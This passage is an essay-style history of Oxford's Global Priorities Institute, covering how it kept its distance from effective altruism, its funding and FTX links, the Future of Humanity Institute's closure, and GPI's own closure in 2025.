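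Still, Thorstad argued on terms the movement accepts. He granted that we should maximise expected value and count future people's welfare, and disputed only the result of the calculation. GPI chose its topics by asking which issues were most crucial to doing the most good. Someone who thought that project misguided would have had little reason to apply there and would have struggled to propose a suitable paper.

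Hiring is harder to judge. GPI recruited partly from the movement, which would tend to bring in people who already agreed with it. Thorstad, an exception, has said he got into the subject mostly because it was a job. His appointment shows that GPI was open to outsiders, but it doesn't show how many other sceptics applied or what happened to them.

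## How GPI kept its distance, and how far

GPI's founders wanted ordinary academics to take the movement's questions seriously, so they planned for some separation from the start.

### Choosing a name

GPI's working name was the Institute for Effective Altruism. Hutchinson gave Wiblin and colleagues several reasons for dropping it, and fear of the movement's reputation was not prominent among them. People new to effective altruism often assume it is only about individuals, whereas GPI also meant to study how governments and international bodies should use their resources. The founders also wanted to make clear that GPI would concentrate on the largest questions rather than on, say, whether to buy fair trade coffee or coffee from poorer countries.

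They looked for a name with few existing connotations, but this mostly counted against other candidates. "Well-being" and "welfare" already had particular academic meanings, which GPI might not have wanted to adopt. Hutchinson thought "effective altruism" was mostly fine in this respect, although it had some connotations in universities. A young movement might also change its name within a few years, leaving an institute at a very old university stuck with the old one. Oxford was happy with the switch, but she did not say that Oxford had asked for it.

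GPI also avoided arguing about whether people should be effective altruists. Hutchinson thought academics had spent too much time on that, and wanted GPI to ask how to do the most good if that is the aim. GPI kept this condition in its 2018–19 report, where it asked what someone should do with given resources "insofar as her aim is to do the most good". A researcher could work on that question without endorsing the movement.

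### Researchers' time and the journal measure

Hutchinson said researchers could spend half their time on work unrelated to GPI's agenda. They would draw up the agenda for the other half together, so that nobody had to work on something they thought useless. She justified the free half as good for their careers, but it would also have helped their independence. A philosopher who had kept publishing conventional papers could get a job elsewhere, so she would be freer to disagree with GPI. It is unclear how closely GPI followed this plan, which dates from before it had hired most of its staff.

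Hutchinson favoured counting articles in top journals because academics largely agree on which journals are best. This also meant that editors and referees outside the movement helped judge whether GPI was succeeding. But she said that people in philosophy think better of metaphysics than of ethics, and better of ethics than of applied ethics, and effective altruism is very applied. GPI therefore expected to do a lot of deliberately theoretical work, which may be easier to publish but harder for a donor to use.

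By late 2021 the Global Priorities Institute called paper counts crude because they did not measure a paper's quality, its importance to GPI's mission or its influence. Over the previous year its researchers had produced seven working papers on its central topics, sent seven such papers to top journals and had two accepted. GPI started to design better measures but paused the project when its research manager resigned.

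Hutchinson's hiring policy worked against this separation. She wanted people who were "relatively value-aligned from the start", because it is hard to keep researchers to a common agenda if they merely work in a related area. This did not have to mean agreeing with the movement's conclusions, and GPI did hire Thorstad. But GPI gave this academic freedom to researchers it had selected partly for their values.

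GPI had also looked for money outside the movement. According to Hutchinson, it won some small academic grants but had little luck with large ones, probably because it wrote the applications quickly. Academic funders often had firm ideas about what they wanted, gave little feedback and took about a year to pay. Effective altruist donors asked for things that GPI wanted to do anyway, and their criticism was useful. Those are good reasons to prefer such donors, but an institute that does so can come to depend on people who already agree with it. A large grant from an ordinary academic funder would probably have done more for GPI's independence than its choice of name did.

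### The "ivory-tower" warning

In its plans for 2022, GPI worried that its research might become too "ivory-tower", with researchers following the concerns of mainstream academia and neglecting those of people practising effective altruism. It promised more direct contact between its researchers and the people who decided the movement's priorities, "for the purpose of steering GPI research".

This is a striking phrase for an academic institute to use about itself, because it invites a friendly audience to influence which papers get written, not just to hear finished ones explained. The idea dates back to at least 2017, when Hutchinson said that GPI had someone from Open Philanthropy on its board partly so that it could ask what work would be useful to them. GPI itself chose to plan for more contact, and the plan does not establish that anyone changed a paper's conclusions as a result.

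As GPI moved closer to effective altruism, it was also building ties with other academics. In the year to late 2021, 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside GPI took part in its three online workshops. It had commitments for 33 chapters of a book on longtermism, 29 from outside authors. It also admitted that its links with disciplines other than philosophy and economics were weak, and planned to look for researchers in psychology, law and history.

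### Vivalt's network

Vivalt took leave from the University of Toronto to become director. Her own research had made her cautious about judging which interventions are best. In the early 2010s she combined studies of popular development programmes, such as bed nets against malaria, deworming drugs and cash transfers, to find out which worked best. Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that the results varied a lot. If effects are that hard to predict in such a well-studied area, predicting them should be even harder where there is less evidence. She wanted GPI to keep working on decisions under uncertainty and to do more empirical research.

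She also proposed a network of loosely affiliated economists at other universities. GPI would tell them about research and funding opportunities and occasionally invite them to a workshop. GPI might also expand into psychology and AI.

By the time GPI released its last agendas in November 2024, the network had become central. Vivalt told a reader that economics and psychology at GPI were best thought of as "stubs", and that most of the work GPI supported went on elsewhere. GPI supported this work with ideas, discussion and meetings rather than money. She argued that universities want a range of specialists, so academics who share an interest tend to end up in different places, and that junior researchers who do well become faculty somewhere else. She concluded that if GPI succeeded, most of its impact would eventually have to come from outside.

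The publications on the Global Priorities Institute's farewell page fit her argument, at least in economics. Research affiliates, not staff, wrote the papers listed there from *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, two of the discipline's leading journals. It's unclear how much GPI helped, because economists who can publish in those journals might have written the same papers without it.

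The network was not a break with effective altruism either. In 2017 Hutchinson already expected GPI to stay fairly small and help start centres at other universities. Vivalt posted her plans on the EA Forum and explained the network by how academia works, not by any wish to get away from the movement. If anything, GPI's topics were moving closer to those of its neighbours. Its farewell page lists 13 philosophy papers on risks from AI and nine on digital minds, and all the dated ones are from 2023 or later. Forethought was taking up both subjects too.

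### FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 amid a multibillion-dollar fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of effective altruism's most prominent donors. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) had named a team of four to give away his money, and three had links with GPI: MacAskill worked there, Aschenbrenner was a research affiliate, and Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, had co-written a GPI working paper.

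It is less clear whether GPI took any of the money. The fund's first grant update covered 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The largest included about $14 million for CEA and $15 million for Longview to distribute to others, partly for global priorities research. The update mentions no grant to GPI, but it describes only some of the grants.

Open Philanthropy's money explains almost all the income that Effective Ventures' accounts record for GPI's fund there in the two years to June 2023, so the fund could not have received a sizeable FTX grant in that period. But GPI also received money through the university, so the accounts don't rule out a grant paid there by the Future Fund or Longview.

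Some of GPI's neighbours were more involved with Bankman-Fried. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a summer when it seemed every other person at Trajan House, including FHI staff, was travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning his giving. Our World in Data, another tenant, applied for a grant and was offered one, but its board turned the money down after making checks, its director told Fortune (2022).

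MacAskill resigned from the Future Fund and, speaking for himself, said on Twitter that Bankman-Fried had deceived him. GPI does not appear to have commented publicly on FTX's collapse, but research institutes often keep quiet about such things, so its silence is not evidence of what its staff thought.

The following February, 80,000 Hours removed a line from its website saying it was affiliated with GPI and FHI, according to a comment in *barkbellowroar's quick takes*, a thread on the EA Forum. It also removed its references to CEA and Giving What We Can, so it was probably not distancing itself from GPI in particular.

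### FHI and the Faculty of Philosophy

FHI belonged to the same faculty as GPI, but its researchers did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic ways. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". GPI had chosen to be judged by the faculty's standards.

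In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024, according to the closing statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*. Open Philanthropy had given FHI £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the faculty's history, but much of it went unspent because FHI couldn't hire.

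In autumn 2020, when the freeze on FHI was starting, GPI ran recruitment rounds that led to three more contracts for philosophers, who arrived between August 2021 and January 2022. This is good evidence that the faculty objected to FHI itself, rather than to institutes of this kind or to money from effective altruists.

FHI's staff believed the faculty was deliberately holding them back. It had taken 308 emails to get one small grant paid into FHI's account, and the staff adopted "the Oxford" as a unit for that much work. Jan Kulveit, a researcher, was offered money to extend his COVID-19 forecasts to the whole world, but accepting it through the university proved too difficult and the expansion never happened.

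The university also complained that FHI staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. These were minor problems, but they annoyed people whose cooperation FHI needed. FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, which Ough's sources said was badly received.

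Anders Sandberg, who had worked at FHI since 2006, blamed both the faculty and FHI. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell quoted him on FHI's "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". But in FHI's final report, he wrote that the institute had not put enough effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. He also wrote that it had several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and had partly failed to replace its informal way of working as it grew. Sandberg had reason to defend FHI, so his admissions deserve more weight than his complaint.

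Matters got worse in January 2023, when Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and concluded in August that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. The freeze had begun more than two years earlier, so the email scandal cannot have caused it. A commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who had been consulted in a review of FHI's place at Oxford, said relations were already "highly dysfunctional" before the scandal.

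Bostrom told Ough that the university said it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage it, and that it denied the closure was connected with the email. Oxford's public statements were vaguer. A spokesperson told Cherwell that closing FHI had been a difficult decision and thanked its researchers. The university told Ough only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research.

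### Did GPI navigate Oxford better?

When FHI closed, one commenter suggested that GPI seemed to have managed its relationship with Oxford better. Ough similarly called GPI less zany and "more academically legible". The hiring record supports this. GPI was also easier to accommodate because FHI had grown larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

GPI also closed, 15 months after FHI. FHI had lasted almost 19 years and GPI only seven and a half. When FHI was that old, in about 2013, it was still growing, and its worst trouble with the faculty came years later. GPI may have stayed on good terms partly because it was younger and smaller.

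GPI's closure is only weak evidence that it got on badly with the faculty, since an institute on good terms with its university can still lose its director or run short of money. The faculty's part in ending FHI is well documented, and there is no comparable evidence that it pushed GPI out. GPI therefore probably did handle Oxford better than FHI did. But it never obtained a permanent place there, which would have required endowed posts as well as good relations.

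### The end of GPI

GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason on its farewell page. In her reply about the last agendas, Vivalt said that money was tighter and that she had resigned for personal reasons. Adam Bales, one of the philosophers GPI had recruited during FHI's freeze, was to be acting director. In July 2025 the latest award to GPI listed on Open Philanthropy's website was still the one from October 2023.

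A month before GPI closed, it still had some money in its fund at Effective Ventures, but not enough for many new contracts. The four-year award of June 2021 was also due to end around then, if the published date is reliable.

Nobody involved seems to have explained publicly why GPI closed, so the reasons are conjecture. barkbellowroar described the movement's apparent separation from Oxford University as a significant change since FTX, but gave no evidence that FTX caused GPI to close. A simpler explanation is that GPI needed both a new director and new long-term funding, and finding both at once was too hard. This fits the known facts, but so would a decision by the university or the researchers.

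GPI's staff dispersed, and it published the destinations of only its predoctoral researchers in economics. Early in 2025, GPI listed Greaves as a professor at Oxford who also worked at the Institute for Future Studies. MacAskill is at Forethought. Vivalt kept her post at Toronto throughout.

No single organisation has taken over the research of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). On its farewell page, GPI said it expected a community of interested researchers to continue many strands of the work, pointed them to its three agendas and invited readers to sign up for news of any future efforts. When a forum user asked how to support similar work, barkbellowroar replied that Forethought was now doing something else and that none of the organisations GPI had listed worked directly on the philosophy of setting priorities. Much of that work now depends on academics in many different departments,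 as Vivalt had planned, but they have no institute to bring them together.
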